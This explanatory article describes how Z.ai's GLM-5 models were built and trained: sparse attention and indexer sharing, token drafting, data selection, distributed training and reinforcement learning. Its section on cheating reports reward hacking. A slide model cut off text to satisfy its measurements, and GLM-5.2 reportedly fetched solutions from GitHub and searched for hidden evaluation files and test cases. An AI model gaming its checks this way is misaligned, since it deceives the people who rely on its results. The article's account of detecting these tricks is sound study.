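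DSA came within 0.35 points of full attention, even though it was applied in every layer instead of half of them. At 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, it scored slightly higher than the original. The other methods had more trouble with tasks that depended on exact details. On RepoQA, which tests whether a model can find a particular function in a large body of code, the best of them scored 58.50, against 65.83 for full attention. This matters because Z.ai meant the model for software engineering. But on HELMET-ICL, which tests learning from many examples in the prompt, SimpleGDN beat full attention by 4.48 points.

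The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. They ran on a different model, and Z.ai trained them on texts of 64,000 tokens, so their scores at 128,000 also reflect the unfamiliar length. The test of DSA used 150 billion tokens in the second stage, more than seven times as many as the conversion of GLM-5. But the gap between 0.35 points and 5.69 or more is wide, and the losses with the other methods already appeared at 64,000 tokens.

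### Drafting several tokens at once

Each token the model writes normally takes one pass through all its layers, and reading the parameters from memory often takes longer than the calculations. Multi-token prediction (MTP) can produce more than one token per pass. The extra layer in GLM-5.1's files drafts the next few tokens with little computation, and the main model then checks the draft in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first mistake, replaces the wrong token with its own and discards the rest. If the layer drafts four tokens and the third is wrong, the pass still produces three tokens. Mistakes in a draft waste time but do not make the text worse, because the main model corrects or discards them.

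A model would ordinarily need a separate extra layer for each token it drafts ahead. At almost 10 billion parameters per layer, drafting three tokens would require about 30 billion parameters, and each layer would need its own cache. DeepSeek-V3 has only one such layer, which was trained to predict one extra token but runs twice in use to draft two. Because the layer wasn't trained for the second step, the main model rejects the second token more often.

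Z.ai trained GLM-5's drafting layer on three steps, using the same parameters for each. This trains the layer to draft tokens further ahead without taking up more memory than DeepSeek's. With four drafting steps, the main model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, 8 percent more than DeepSeek-V3.2's 2.55. Z.ai measured this on its own unpublished prompts. The two models also differ in many other ways, so sharing parameters may not account for all of the gain.

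### From 200,000 to 1 million tokens

The indexers' computation became the main obstacle to a longer context window. With GLM-5.1's design, processing a token at the end of a 1-million-token text would take about 770 billion operations, 670 billion of them in the indexers.

Much of this work is redundant. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, compared the tokens selected by different layers of a 30-billion-parameter model that uses DSA. Adjacent layers shared 70 to 100 percent of their selected tokens. *IndexCache* therefore removes most of the indexers and lets each layer without one reuse the selection of the nearest earlier layer that has one.

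Which indexers remain matters a lot if the model gets no further training. When the team kept every fourth one, the average score on five long-text tests fell from 50.2 to 43.0. They then tried removing indexers one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least worsened the model's predictions on sample texts. With a quarter of the indexers left, the average was 49.9. At 200,000 tokens, this model read the input in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5 and wrote 86 tokens per second instead of 58.

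Bai and colleagues also applied the method to GLM-5. Keeping every fourth indexer reduced the average score from 78.4 to 72.7 and the score on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a long list of connections, from 92.7 to 74.9. Keeping the indexers in the layers chosen by the search instead gave an average of 78.0 and a GraphWalks score of 90.3. The model ran at least 1.3 times as fast on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports a similar pattern on DeepSeek-V3.2. Keeping a quarter of the indexers caused no statistically significant loss on three long-text benchmarks, but keeping one in 32 lowered the score on one of them, LongBench v2, by almost 30 points.

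The alternative to searching is to train the model with shared selections, so that each remaining indexer learns to serve several layers. With this training, a simple regular pattern averaged 50.6 in the 30-billion-parameter model, against 51.0 for the original. Z.ai used this method in GLM-5.2 and called it IndexShare. One layer runs an indexer and the next three reuse its selection. Z.ai introduced the pattern during mid-training, with texts of 128,000 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*.

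With this change, GLM-5.2's files contain 534,198,528 fewer parameters than GLM-5.1's, exactly the number in 57 indexers. This leaves 21 of the 78 layers with their own indexer, slightly more than a quarter, because the pattern has a few exceptions in the first layers. GLM-5.2 also rotates the position numbers more slowly, which helps it distinguish positions over much longer distances.

Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* gives the saving in operations per token as a factor of 2.9 at 1 million tokens. A count from the configuration gives about 2.7. Raschka points out that this estimate covers only computation, so the model is not 2.9 times as fast, because moving data and managing the cache also take time.

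GLM-5.2 also drafts better, raising the average number of tokens accepted at a time from 4.56 to 5.47 in Z.ai's tests. These figures are not comparable with GLM-5's 2.76, which was measured with four-token drafts that could yield at most five tokens. Part of the gain came from reusing the indexer's selection and the cache across drafting steps, and the rest from changes to how the model checks its drafts and learns to draft.

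IndexShare does much less for memory. Every layer still needs its own latents, which take up 94 gigabytes at 1 million tokens. Only the indexers' keys shrink, from about 21 gigabytes to 6, so the total falls by 13 percent. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead shares the stored keys and lets each layer make its own selection, which reduced the indexers' storage on DeepSeek-V3.2 by 61 percent. On that model and GLM-5, its selections captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention weight than those of IndexCache. DeepSeek went further and compressed the main cache. In its V4-Flash model, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 20 of the 41 layers that attend to the whole text read a cache compressed 128 to 1, and the other 21 use an indexer that selects only 512 entries.

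## What was the base model trained on, and how?

Z.ai almost certainly built GLM-5.1 on GLM-5's base model, which was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That would be about 21 trillion words of English text. GLM-4.5 was trained on 23 trillion tokens.

### The token budget

Z.ai used short texts for most of the training and lengthened them in three steps during mid-training. The *GLM-5* report gives the lengths and token counts. The last column shows how many full-length texts would fit in each stage's token count.

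| Stage | Longest text, in tokens | Tokens | Share | Full-length texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,000 | 27 trillion | 94.6% | 6.6 billion |
| Mid-training, first stage | 32,000 | 1 trillion | 3.5% | 31 million |
| Mid-training, second stage | 128,000 | 500 billion | 1.8% | 3.8 million |
| Mid-training, third stage | 200,000 | 50 billion | 0.2% | 250,000 |

The *GLM-5* model card describes the whole amount as pre-training data, although 1.55 trillion of those tokens were used in mid-training. The later conversion to sparse attention used another 23 billion tokens.

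Z.ai reused GLM-4.5's batch sizes. The training program adjusted the model's parameters after each batch, and batches grew from 16 million to 64 million tokens over the first 500 billion tokens. Pre-training took roughly 430,000 adjustments in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose from zero to 0.0002, then fell to 0.00004 by the end of pre-training and 0.00001 by the end of mid-training. As a result, the long documents and software projects used in mid-training changed the network in much smaller steps than the earlier web pages did.

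### Choosing web pages

Most of the documents in GLM-4.5's pre-training were English and Chinese web pages. According to the *GLM-4.5* report, Z.ai sorted the pages into buckets by quality, discarded the lowest bucket and repeated pages from the higher ones, using the best bucket more than three times. Token budgets count these repetitions, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. Z.ai refined this selection process for GLM-5.

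Some sites generate many similar pages from a template, and many of these pages scored well. MinHash, a standard method for finding duplicates by comparing short runs of words, missed them. Z.ai added SemDedup, which turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes pages whose embeddings are very close.

For GLM-5, Z.ai added two classifiers, small models that score documents. One follows DataComp-LM, a research project on choosing training data, and uses sentence embeddings to find good pages that the existing classifiers missed. The other detects knowledge about the world. Z.ai trained it on Wikipedia entries and examples labeled by a language model, then used it to recover informative pages from the medium- and low-quality part of the crawl. A filter for good writing would discard a badly written page even if it were the only source for a fact,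 such as the opening date of a small railway station.

### Code, mathematics and science

Z.ai took new snapshots of the main code-hosting sites and collected more web pages that contain code. After it removed near-duplicates, it had 28 percent more unique tokens of code than before. Z.ai also corrected mismatched metadata in files from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code.

Classifiers for each programming language sort the code into three quality tiers. Training repeats the best tier and leaves out the worst. For GLM-5, Z.ai added classifiers for less common languages such as Scala, Swift and Lua. For GLM-4.5, it also applied a fill-in-the-middle task to all source code, in which the model uses the code before and after a missing section to fill it in, as an editor's autocomplete must.

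Z.ai took the mathematics and science documents from web pages, books and papers, and kept only the most educational ones. It scored long documents in pieces and combined the results, which is more accurate than scoring them whole. Its filters were meant to "strictly avoid the use of synthetic, AI-generated, or template-based data", but the report gives no error rate for them.

That exclusion applies only to the mathematics and science documents. Mid-training included synthetic agent trajectories, which are generated records of a model working through a task with tools, and artificially constructed long texts. GLM-5's mid-training builds on GLM-4.5's, which also included a reasoning model's solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems.

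Z.ai tested the two base models before post-training:

| Test | GLM-4.5 base | GLM-5 base |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (programming) | 78.1 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 28.1 | 34.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 70.1 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.0 | 56.4 |

The changes to the data could explain the gains in programming and factual knowledge, but GLM-5 also has twice as many parameters, and it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. The losses in mathematics are harder to explain, because GLM-5 is larger and had more training, and the report doesn't discuss them. Perhaps the older data contained more worked solutions in the style of these tests and the stricter filters removed them, but Z.ai published no experiment on this. The finished GLM-5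 scored 92.7 on the 2026 AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, so the weakness was gone after post-training.

### Learning from issues and pull requests

In mid-training, Z.ai joined issues, pull requests, commits and diffs into single sequences with the relevant source files. In ordinary training data, these items are in separate documents. Programmers usually discuss a bug or a requested feature in an issue, then propose a change to the code in a pull request. The change consists of one or more commits, and a diff shows which lines each commit removes and adds.

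Here is an invented miniature of such a sequence. The labels are also invented, and a real sequence would contain many more files.

```
ISSUE: Night shifts show negative hours
    A shift from 22:00 to 6:00 appears as -16 hours.

FILE hours.py
    def hours(start, end):
        return end - start

FILE payroll.py
    def pay(start, end, rate):
        return hours(start, end) * rate

PULL REQUEST: Handle shifts that pass midnight

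DIFF hours.py
-       return end - start
+       return (end - start) % 24

DIFF test_hours.py
+       assert hours(22, 6) == 8
```

The operation `% 24` takes the remainder after division by 24, which turns −16 into 8. The model still has to predict each next token. When it reaches the line that begins with a plus sign, it has little reason to expect `% 24` from the old code alone. It has good reason to expect it from the issue, since a shift that passes midnight comes out exactly 24 hours short. Training makes the correct continuation more likely, which strengthens the network's connections between a user's complaint and its cause. The model has to locate the fault in `hours.py` to predict the diff's heading, although a user might first notice a wrong payment from `payroll.py`, and it has to work out the right answer to predict the last line.

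Z.ai collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, totaling about 160 billion unique tokens. It relaxed its standards for repositories but filtered individual issues more strictly. It also retrieved more source files for each pair than it had for GLM-4.5. The average pair has 16,000 tokens, four times the pre-training limit, which is why the material belongs in mid-training. If Z.ai used each pair once, the pairs made up about a tenth of the mid-training tokens.

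A merged pull request shows the final fix but usually leaves out the searches, failed attempts and test runs that led to it. The synthetic agent trajectories include some of these steps, and Z.ai increased the share of these trajectories in the later stages of mid-training.

### Long texts

The natural long texts came from books, academic papers and the general collection. Z.ai filtered them by length, duplication and perplexity, and gave more weight to fields rich in knowledge.

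Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long input. To counter this, Z.ai also built artificial long texts by interleaving documents that closely resemble one another. A model reading such a text has to connect distant passages separated by similar but irrelevant material. In the last stage, Z.ai added a small amount of data modeled on MRCR, an OpenAI test in which a model has to find a specific reply in a long conversation with several near-identical requests. This presumably helps recall in long sessions, but it also makes GLM-5's MRCR scores weaker evidence of general ability.

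Z.ai found that the last stage, at 200,000 tokens, also improved the model's performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The report gives no scores for this comparison. That stage also added 50 billion training tokens and the new conversation data, so the greater length may not have caused the improvement.

### Spreading the model over many chips

Training takes far more memory than inference. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) attributes most of training's memory use to the parameters, their gradients, the values the optimizer stores between steps, and activations. Activations are each layer's intermediate results, which the training program needs again to compute the gradients.

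Z.ai does not say how many bytes it used for each parameter. A common arrangement uses 14: two for a working copy, four for a more precise copy, four for the gradient and four for Muon's fading sum of past gradients. For 754 billion parameters this comes to 10.6 terabytes, seven times the size of the released files. That would fill 132 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for activations. With AdamW the total would be 13.6 terabytes because, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) points out, Adam stores two values per parameter and Muon only one.

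The report describes four ways of dividing the work, which Z.ai combined:

| Kind of parallelism | What the chips divide | What they have to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The texts in a batch | Gradients |
| Pipeline | The layers, in consecutive stages | Each token's list of numbers, between stages |
| Expert | The experts in each layer | Each token's list, to and from its experts |
| Context | A single long text | Queries, keys and values for attention |

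Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle while they wait for another stage. During the backward pass, each stage computes the error signal that the previous stage needs and the gradients of its own parameters, which no other stage needs. Z.ai postponed some of the parameter gradient calculations and ran them during the idle time.

Long texts also make chips wait. Dense attention makes about 50 times as many comparisons for one text of 200,000 tokens as for 50 texts of 4,000, so a chip that received the long text would hold up all the others. Z.ai's program therefore reorders the texts by how much work they need, moves parts of the attention computation between chips, and assigns more chips to a long text than to a short one.

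### Saving memory

The report explains five memory savings but gives no measurements in gigabytes. The figures here are illustrations based on the model's dimensions.

Each chip handles several pipeline stages and would normally keep a full set of gradients for each. Z.ai instead divided the gradients among the chips that hold the same stages. Each chip kept only two full sets at a time, filling one while the chips combined the other. Suppose a chip has eight stages with 3 gigabytes of gradients each, and 16 chips share them. Full sets for every stage would take 24 gigabytes of memory per chip. With Z.ai's method, the divided gradients take 1.5 gigabytes and the two full sets take 6, for a total of 7.5.

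The first pipeline stages process several groups of texts before any error signal comes back, so their activations pile up. Z.ai moved these to the server's ordinary memory and fetched them back just before they were needed. The transfers ran alongside other calculations, so they added almost no time, according to the report. Z.ai also discarded some activations and recomputed them later.

The AdamW optimizer adjusts each parameter separately, so a chip can update its share without the rest, but the Muon optimizer has to orthogonalize whole matrices. A simple implementation of Muon collects all the parameters on every chip, which causes a brief surge in memory use and sends the same data many times. In Z.ai's version, each chip collects only the parts it is responsible for and computes while the data are arriving.

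Without this division, chips may also repeat one another's calculations. *Dion* (2025) found this problem in an earlier distributed version of Muon from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In theory, Muon should add only 0.5 percent to the computation for a model with 405 billion parameters, assuming no work is repeated. *DMuon* (2026), from the X Square Robot team, removed the repetition and brought the time per training step to within 2 percent of AdamW's on average. Z.ai's approach is therefore plausible, though the report doesn't give timings for it.

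The output layer computes 154,880 scores at every position, so a text of 202,752 tokens produces 31 billion scores, or 126 gigabytes at four bytes each. Z.ai processed the text in pieces and cleared the memory after each one. With 50 pieces, peak memory for the scores would be 2.5 gigabytes.

Multi-token prediction, which drafts upcoming tokens, needs an input table, a layer and an output table. Placing all three on the last pipeline stage would overload it, so Z.ai moved the input table and the layer to the stage before. It kept the output table on the last stage, where it could share its 0.95 billion parameters with the main model's output table. At 14 bytes per parameter, sharing saves about 13 gigabytes.

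### What the report leaves out

The *GLM-5* report doesn't state how many chips Z.ai used to train the base model, what type they were, how long the training took or what it cost. It also doesn't give the sizes of the groups in its parallel arrangement, so the number of chips can't be calculated from them. Meta published these sizes for its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, and *Dion* quotes them: each matrix was split over 8 chips, the layers over 16 pipeline stages, and the data over 128 groups. Multiplying these gives 16,384 chips.

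The report describes the training data by type and names a few collections, such as Software Heritage, but it has no list of sources, so an outsider can't check whether a particular book, website or repository was included. The token count and the number of active parameters are enough to estimate the total computation, but the time and cost also depend on the speed of the chips and how much of that speed the training program used.

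## How was it trained to work as a software agent?

An agent is a model that works on a task by using tools such as a command line or a web browser, reading what comes back and choosing its next action. Z.ai turned GLM-5's base model into one in five stages, which the *GLM-5* report describes in this order:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples | Conversation, reasoning and the use of tools |
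| Reasoning RL (reinforcement learning) | Its own attempts at problems with checkable answers | Mathematics, science and programming |
| Agentic RL | Its own attempts at tasks that require many tool calls | Software engineering and web research |
| General RL | Its own answers to everyday requests | Accuracy, tone and writing |
| Distillation | Comparison with earlier versions of itself | Recovering skills lost along the way |

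Z.ai has published this much detail only for GLM-5.

### Worked examples

The supervised fine-tuning examples cover general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work. Z.ai used far more coding and agent examples than it had for GLM-4.5. It also raised the maximum example length to 202,752 tokens, the full context window, so that one example can hold a long working session.

To collect these sessions, Z.ai built working software environments, had models attempt tasks in them and kept the good attempts, a procedure called rejection sampling. It also used reinforcement learning to train specialist models that could supply better examples. For mathematics and science, it kept only problems that were hard for its previous model, GLM-4.7.

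Even a successful session often contains mistakes. For example, a model fixing the payroll program that showed negative hours for night shifts might first edit `payroll.py`, see the test fail, and then find the fault in `hours.py`. Training on the whole session would also teach the model to make the wrong edit, but cutting that edit would remove the example of recovering from a mistake. Z.ai kept such mistakes in the text but masked them, so their tokens don't count toward the training error. The model learns to predict the correction with the mistake as context, without being trained to make the mistake.

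The examples also taught GLM-5 when to think, meaning when to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. With interleaved thinking, the model does this before every response and every tool call. After a failed test, for example, it can reason about the error message before it edits another file. Anthropic's Claude models had interleaved thinking first.

Preserved thinking keeps the model's reasoning in the context when the user sends another message. If the model has already worked out why a library can't handle time zones, it can reread that reasoning instead of repeating the work and perhaps reaching a different conclusion. The stored reasoning takes up part of the context window. Users can also turn thinking off for a simple request and back on for a hard one.

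### Reasoning: 32 attempts at each problem

In the second stage, GLM-5 practiced on a roughly even mixture of mathematics, science, programming, and problems that require tools. For each problem it made 32 attempts, and a checking program or a judge model gave each attempt a reward R of 1 or 0. Z.ai used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares every attempt with the others in its group:

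A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A is called the advantage. If 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the model has no difference to learn from. Z.ai therefore needed problems of the right difficulty, and in mathematics and science it chose ones that GLM-4.7 solved rarely or never but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

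Reinforcement learning uses two programs to run the model. A fast inference engine writes the attempts, and a training engine calculates how to adjust the parameters. The two round and order their arithmetic differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical. The adjustment is then based on probabilities that differ from those that produced the attempt. Z.ai dealt with this by adding a technique called IcePop to GRPO. The quantity that training reduces is

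loss = −average of [pop(ρ) × min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × A)]

The average runs over the tokens of each attempt and then over the 32 attempts. Apart from A, the terms are:

- ρ is the token's probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine, both with the weights that wrote the attempt.
- pop(ρ) equals ρ if ρ lies between 1/β and β, and zero otherwise. Z.ai set β to 2, so the limits are 0.5 and 2.
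- r is the token's probability under the weights now in training divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the attempt, both in the training engine.
- clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.28 with 1.28.

Take one token from a successful attempt, with an advantage of 1.73. The inference engine gave it a probability of 0.20. No adjustment has happened yet, so r is 1. The result depends on the training engine's probability for the same token:

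| Training engine's probability | ρ | pop(ρ) | pop(ρ) × r × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, training makes the token more likely. In the other two rows, the engines' values differ by more than a factor of two, so the token has no effect on the adjustment.

Clipping limits how far one set of attempts can move the model. If a good token has already become 1.4 times as likely, min selects 1.28 × A, which no longer depends on the weights, so the token stops affecting the update. According to the report, however, Z.ai trained this stage "entirely on-policy", meaning the attempts always came from the current weights, so r stays at 1 and clipping rarely or never has an effect.

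To speed up improvement, Z.ai also removed the term in the original IcePop loss that penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior.

### Why the indexer made training collapse

GLM-5's sparse attention caused a more serious mismatch. Z.ai found that training could succeed or fail depending on the routine used to pick the indexer's top 2,048 tokens in each layer. With fast routines written for Nvidia's CUDA or in the TileLang language, performance and entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are) both dropped sharply after only a few steps.

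These routines are non-deterministic, so they can return different selections for the same scores. The report doesn't explain why, but ties are a likely cause. When several tokens tie around place 2,048, a routine that runs thousands of comparisons in parallel may keep whichever one it happens to reach first. A different selection in one layer changes the next layer's input, and therefore its scores. By the last layer, the training engine may be calculating probabilities from different parts of the text than the inference engine used.

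Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem with their routers, and routing replay is a known remedy. The inference engine records which experts it chose for each token, and the training engine reuses those choices. For a model of GLM-5's shape, this means recording 600 small numbers per token, eight for each of 75 layers. Recording the indexers' choices would take 2,048 numbers in each of 78 layers, or about 640 kilobytes per token at four bytes per number. A rollout that filled the context window would need about 130 gigabytes, which the inference engine would also have to send to the training engine.

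Z.ai switched to `torch.topk`, PyTorch's standard selection function. It is slightly slower, but it always returns the same selection for the same scores, and according to the report it brought substantial gains. The two engines can still round the scores differently, so the switch reduces the mismatch without removing it. Z.ai also froze the indexers' parameters during reinforcement learning, which saved time and kept the indexers from becoming unstable.

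### Long tasks leave chips idle

An attempt at a mathematics problem is a single piece of text, but in agentic RL an attempt, or rollout, may include dozens of tool calls, and some rollouts take far longer than others. Suppose 32 groups of chips each run one rollout, and 31 finish in 10 minutes while the last takes two hours. If training has to wait for all of them, the chips are idle 89 percent of the time on average.

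Z.ai therefore put generation and training on separate chips and let them run asynchronously, so neither waits for the other. The inference engine produces rollouts continuously. Once enough have finished, the training engine uses them to update the weights, and after a set number of updates it sends the new weights to the inference engine. A program called the Multi-Task Rollout Orchestrator starts the rollouts and controls how many come from each type of task. It can run more than 1,000 rollouts at once.

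Z.ai also avoided processing the same text repeatedly. Each tool call adds to a history that the model has already processed, and the stored results of that processing, called the KV cache, are on particular chips. Z.ai's routing sends every request from one rollout to those same chips, so they only have to process the new text. If a rollout has 50 turns that add 2,000 tokens each, the chips process 100,000 tokens in total. Without the cache, they would reprocess the full history at every turn, for a total of 2.55 million tokens.

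The disadvantage of asynchronous training is that the model changes during a rollout. A rollout that begins under version 40 may end under version 44, with parts generated by every version in between. The current model is then trained on tokens that earlier versions generated and that it might not have generated itself. Correcting for this exactly would require each token's probability under the version that generated it, as calculated by the training engine. Z.ai would have to keep many old versions to do this, and one copy of the weights takes up 1.5 terabytes.

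When the inference engine receives new weights, its rollouts come from a different model, which changes the optimization problem. Z.ai therefore resets the optimizer at each update so that it doesn't carry over gradients from earlier rollouts.

### Keeping asynchronous training stable

Z.ai's first precaution was to pass token IDs, the numbers of entries in the model's vocabulary, between the two engines instead of text. If the inference engine returned only text, the training engine would have to split it into tokens again and might split it differently. For example, the model might write "midnight" as "mid" and "night", while the standard split has one token for the whole word. The training engine would then calculate the probability of a token the model never chose, and all later tokens would be one place out of line with their records. Z.ai's gateway therefore stores the original token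 IDs of every rollout. The report calls this method token-in-token-out and describes it as critical for asynchronous training.

The loss also had to change. As before, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the advantage depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the group's average. Only tokens that the model wrote count, not the output of its tools. The report's first formula for this stage averages the differences from the group's mean, which would always give zero. The formula that the training can actually use comes later and applies to single tokens. Training increases

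objective = average of [f(r) × A × log(p_now)]

where p_now is the token's probability under the current weights, and r is p_now divided by the probability that the inference engine recorded when it wrote the token. That record replaces the exact old probability, so Z.ai doesn't need the old versions. The function f(r) equals r if r lies between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, and zero otherwise.

The report doesn't give the limits for agentic RL. With the 0.2 and 0.28 from the reasoning stage, a token that had a probability of 0.50 during the rollout would count as follows:

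| Probability now | r | f(r) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.10 | The token counts |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0 | Training ignores it |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 | Training ignores it |

Ordinary clipping would still count the token in the last row if the attempt was successful, because training would be moving its probability back up toward the old value. Z.ai's two-sided rule drops it, on the grounds that a token whose probability has changed this much provides little information about the current model. The rule discards some useful information to keep training stable. The recorded probabilities are also approximate, and the report acknowledges that they introduce some bias.

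Z.ai records which versions of the model produced each rollout and discards the rollout if the oldest version is too far behind the current one. With a limit of five versions, for example, a rollout that began under version 40 would be discarded once training reached version 46. Long rollouts span more versions, so this rule removes more of them, and a strict limit would remove many of the long tasks that Z.ai wanted the model to learn. The report doesn't give the limit or the share of rollouts discarded.

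Software environments sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model's work, and counting a crash as a failure would penalize good code. Z.ai records why each rollout failed and removes those whose environment crashed. If more than half of a group remains, it repeats some of the valid rollouts to restore the group to its original size. Otherwise it drops the whole group. For example, if 10 rollouts in a group of 16 were valid, it would repeat six of them, but if only seven were valid, it would drop the group.

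### Environments built from real bugs

Agentic RL needs tasks whose results a program can check. For software engineering, Z.ai collected real issues from public projects together with the pull requests that resolved them. It filtered the pairs with rules and a language model and sorted them into bug fixes, new features, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and other tasks. An automated system based on the RepoLaunch framework then worked out how to install each project and run its tests. A language model wrote the code that reads the test results.

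A rollout succeeds only if it passes two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is solved. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass afterwards. In the payroll example, a test that a shift from 22:00 to 6:00 lasts eight hours would be fail-to-pass, and a test for a shift from 9:00 to 17:00 would be pass-to-pass. Without the second test, a rollout could succeed even if the model broke day shifts while fixing night shifts.

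Z.ai built more than 10,000 of these environments from thousands of projects in nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby. Real issues often leave out details that the tests check, such as the name of a new function, so Z.ai added those details to the task descriptions.

The developer also generated thousands of tasks for the command line. A language model drafted many new tasks from a set of real ones, and an agent built each draft into a task with instructions, tests and a container, a self-contained system in which the work takes place. Another agent then revised the tasks and looked for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. More than 90 percent of the containers could be built. An agent also wrote further tasks based on technical web pages and revised each one until it passed an automatic check. Such a check can confirm that a task runs, but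 it is weaker evidence that the task is sensible or that its tests measure the right thing.

To create training questions for web research, Z.ai extracted facts from more than 2 million pages and linked them in a graph. It started from fairly obscure people, places and things, followed their links, and had a language model write questions that combine several facts. It removed a question if a model without tools answered it correctly at least once in eight attempts, or if an early search agent could solve it in a few steps. Finally, it rejected questions with more than one valid answer or inconsistent evidence.

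In this work, Z.ai found that accuracy dropped substantially in very long contexts, such as those over 100,000 tokens, which is half of GLM-5's window. So when Z.ai ran the finished model on search tasks, it replaced all but the five most recent tool results with a short note. This raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 55.3 to 62.0 percent.

### Cheating on slides and on code

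In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes gets a high score without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. Z.ai describes a case from training a specialist model for presentation slides. The model writes slides in HTML, the language of web pages, and its reward had three parts. The first used rules to check the code for properties such as font, color and spacing. The second displayed the slide and measured the size and position of each element. The third checked the finished image for problems such as odd empty areas.

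The model learned to satisfy the measurements in ways that made the slides worse. It avoided overflow by cutting off text that didn't fit in its box, and it manipulated the spacing excessively. Z.ai changed the program that displays and measures the slides so that these tricks no longer worked. After training, the share of pages with the correct 16:9 format rose from 40 to 92 percent. Human judges preferred GLM-5's slides to those of GLM-4.5 in 67.5 percent of comparisons. This suggests that the slides really improved, although the two models differ in much more than their slide training.

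Coding tasks are open to the same problem, because a rollout usually just passes or fails. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that during training, GLM-5.2 downloaded solutions from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and looked for secret test cases to use in its own program. Z.ai added a rule-based filter for suspicious actions, followed by a language model that acts as a judge. GLM-5.2 cheated more often than its predecessor, which suggests that GLM-5.1 also cheated.

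### Everyday answers

General RL covers requests that have no test to pass, such as writing, translation, role-playing and ordinary questions. Z.ai first tried to reduce errors, including false statements and ignored instructions. It also rewarded answers that were empathetic and natural in tone, and answers that met the standards for each type of task.

Z.ai combined three sources of reward. Fixed rules are exact, but they can only check things like length or format. A network trained to output a score is fast and consistent, but the model being trained may learn to exploit its weaknesses. A language model that writes an assessment is harder to exploit, but its scores vary more. Z.ai also included answers by skilled human writers in the training, because models that learn only from model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic.

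### Recovering lost skills

Each stage can damage what the model learned before. Training on conversation, for instance, may change parameters that it needs for mathematics. Z.ai's last stage, on-policy cross-stage distillation, uses the final versions from earlier stages as teachers. The current model, the student, answers problems from a teacher's own training set, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The loss is the one from the reasoning stage with a different advantage:

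A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. The student gets a signal for every token, rather than one reward for a whole attempt. This method also doesn't need a group of attempts for comparison, so Z.ai used one attempt per problem, with 1,024 attempts in each batch.

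The report says that this stage recovers skills from supervised fine-tuning, reasoning RL and general RL. It doesn't list agentic RL, so it is unclear whether the version from the agentic RL stage also served as a teacher.

### The slime framework

Z.ai ran all of this reinforcement learning on slime, its own open-source software. THUDM's GitHub page for *slime* describes it as connecting two existing programs, Megatron for training and SGLang for generating rollouts. In *slime*, Zhu, Xie and Lv (2025) credit both projects and several other open-source reinforcement learning frameworks.

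Developers can write their own code for a new kind of task without changing the rest of slime. An agent program sends requests to the rollout servers over HTTP, as it would to any other model service. Slime can therefore handle both a math problem that takes one answer and a software task that takes hundreds of tool calls.

Much of slime's design is meant to shorten the slowest rollouts. The servers use 8-bit numbers to generate text faster, and the model drafts several tokens ahead. Some chips read long inputs and others write new tokens, so a long history from one rollout doesn't hold up the others. Each server regularly signals that it is working. If a server becomes unhealthy, slime removes it and sends its requests elsewhere.

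If the training engine uses numbers more precise than the 8-bit ones, the two engines will more often assign different probabilities to the same token, so IcePop and the two-sided rule will have more to filter out.

### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.1

Z.ai says it wanted the new training to produce a model that changes its approach when progress stalls, but it has disclosed very little about its methods. According to its documentation page, *GLM-5.1*, a longer context window isn't enough for this, because the model also has to keep to its goal over many hours without accumulating errors or repeating useless experiments.

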